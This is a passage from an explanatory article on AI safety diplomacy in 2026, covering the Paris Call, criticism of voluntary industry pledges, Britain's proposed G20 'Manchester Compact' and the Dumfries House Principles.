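Macron described the result more favorably. According to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*, he wrote that AI posed "real risks to our collective security" and that everyone had to act together. His post said that all the participants had committed to better independent and public assessments of the most advanced models, faster sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and holding developers accountable. But the participants included the American treasury secretary, whose government signed nothing.

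A better defence of the Call is that rival companies and nine governments accepted the same text within four months of the Hugging Face break-in, and that the text openly addresses loss of control. A binding treaty would have taken years, and in the meantime a parliament can borrow the Call's wording on shutdown mechanisms or whistleblowers for its own law. The weakness of this defence is that other voluntary promises had already failed. Barrot himself pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had promised before the summer's incidents to secure their models better. His government then sponsored another set of promises from the same two companies, still with no penalty for breaking them.

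CeSIA's criticism is therefore right about the text as it stands. The Call's effect now depends mostly on who writes the common framework. If the government testing institutes agree on a few tests and publish the results by company, a developer with a bad score would lose customers even without a legal penalty. The declaration will add little to the Hiroshima code if each signatory decides for itself what the framework means.

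### From Paris to the G20

Britain, which succeeds the United States as G20 president in 2027, wants to take the work further through that larger forum, whose members also include China, India and Russia. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Paris meeting that AI would be at the top of his agenda, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), which does not mention the declaration.

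Burnham gave more detail to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI built around four "guardrails", set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
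- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Burnham worried most that AI systems might soon improve themselves with little or no human direction. Britain's AI Security Institute had briefed him on this, and he had questioned Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before the hearing. He promised the institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Those standards could fill some of the gaps in the Paris Call's common framework, although neither government has said the two will be connected.

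Britain intends to seek this agreement before it introduces its own AI law, despite pressure from parliament for stronger domestic oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the Paris Call, whose signatories promise to follow the standards of their national authorities. If Britain waits for an international standard while the Paris Call relies on national ones, a developer in London could have neither for some time. However, Burnham offered companies independent evaluation by the institute in the meantime.

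A further set of promises followed in December, when Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which support a "human-centred approach" to AI. They are named after the Scottish house where King Charles III had invited people to discuss AI. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the principles were drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that runs conferences on British-American relations. Google had not signed in Paris but did sign these principles, which are promises by companies and do not bind any government.

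Under the usual rotation, the G7 presidency passes in 2027 from France to the United States, which signed neither the September Call nor the Paris Call. The United States could still use the presidency to offer the other members its own accord, and some of their companies might welcome a text that sets dates. Britain will need both American and Chinese consent for a G20 compact. Both countries supported the G20's AI principles in 2019, but those were very loose.
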